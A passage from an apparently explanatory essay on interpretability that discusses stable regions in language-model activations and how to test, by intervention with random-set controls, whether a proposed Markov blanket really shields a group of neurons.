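These results also give an estimate of leakage, the information about the past that bypasses the blanket. In the easy version, knowing the previous cluster improved predictions of the next one by 0.104 nats, and also knowing the cluster before that added 0.011 nats, which is the leakage estimate. In the medium version the two numbers were 0.032 and 0.005, so proportionally more information bypassed the blanket. In the hard version both were close to zero, and leakage was negligible only because there was almost no dependence for the clusters to screen off.

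Abdullah X gave the clustering algorithm the number of states to find and used the true states to name the clusters. Neither step would be possible with an ordinary language model, and he makes no claim about such models.

### Stable regions

Interventions can also find geometric boundaries. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activation vectors for two prompts after a model's first layer and moved in small steps along the straight line from one to the other. At each step, they put the intermediate vector back into the model and measured how far the output had moved.

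Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They take this to mean that both vectors lie in the same region.

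They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models of different sizes. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the jumps were sharper with more training and in larger models. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

These regions are much larger than the pieces that a network's individual neurons divide the space into. Between two prompts, the output usually jumps once, while hundreds or thousands of neurons in a single layer change sign.

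Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning, but their examples fit about equally well with the simpler explanation that the regions follow differences in the last token. The pairs with the smoothest changes nearly always ended in the same token, even when they had nothing else in common, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After one layer, the vector at the last position probably still encodes mostly the last token.

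*Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* describes follow-up experiments on GPT-2 Large. The flat stretches became flatter and the jumps sharper with every layer. Holding the MLP blocks' outputs constant along the line eliminated the effect, while doing the same for the attention blocks made little difference.

Like any geometric boundary, the edge of a stable region divides activation vectors, not neurons. The experiments are still useful for testing a blanket because they show that a small change in activity may have no effect at one point in activation space and a large effect at another. If a test changes neurons' activity only slightly, they could appear independent just because the activations were in the middle of a region.

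### What a test of a proposed blanket would have to show

None of these experiments directly tests whether the outside affects the inside only through a proposed blanket. A researcher could test this by running the network on one input, holding the blanket at its values from that run, and replacing the outside's activations with those from a different input. If the outside affects the inside only through the blanket, the inside should not change.

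For example, suppose neurons B and E always have the same value in recorded texts, and a later neuron, I, copies E. In the recordings, B is a perfect blanket between E and I. But if the researcher holds B at 1 and sets E to 0, I falls to 0, which shows that E influences I without going through B.

The inside of the blanket has to be in later layers than the activity the researcher changes. A network computes all the neurons in a layer from earlier layers, so changing one neuron has no effect on the others in its layer, and any blanket drawn within a single layer would pass the test. The dependence graphs of SAE entries described earlier are each drawn within a single layer, so this test cannot confirm or refute any blankets read from them.

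An inside that responds to nothing would pass this test too, so the researcher should also change the blanket while leaving the outside alone, and check that the inside responds. Only blanket members that influence the inside should have this effect. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) warns that an ordinary Markov blanket doesn't account for interventions, so it may differ from a set of variables that still predicts well under intervention. For instance, wet pavement belongs to a sprinkler's blanket, but if someone wets the pavement with a hose, it is no longer evidence about the sprinkler.

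The change in the inside will rarely be exactly zero, so the researcher has to compare it with the change that occurs when a random set of the same size, from the same layers, replaces the blanket. If the change is smaller with the blanket than with any of 99 random sets, the result is significant at the 1% level. Five random sets are too few to reach that level. An untrained copy of the network is again a useful control.

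*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes three tests for circuits, groups of connected components that are supposed to perform a task. One could adapt these tests to the group inside a blanket. Equivalence requires the circuit alone to do the task as well as the full model. Independence requires the performance of what remains after removing the circuit to be statistically unrelated to the original model's. Minimality requires that removing any connection from the circuit cause a significant loss. Minimality would need care in a redundant group like the six "an" neurons, where removing any one makes almost no difference, so the test could wrongly count each neuron as unnecessary. Testing pairs and larger subsets avoids this mistake, but the number of subsets doubles with every added neuron, from 64 for six neurons to more than a million for 20.

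Mixing activations from two inputs also creates combinations that never occur in normal use. If the inside changes, the cause may be the unusual combination rather than a failure of the blanket to shield the inside from the outside. Taking the replacement values from similar inputs reduces this problem, and repeating the test with many different replacements would show whether the result depends on a few unusual ones.
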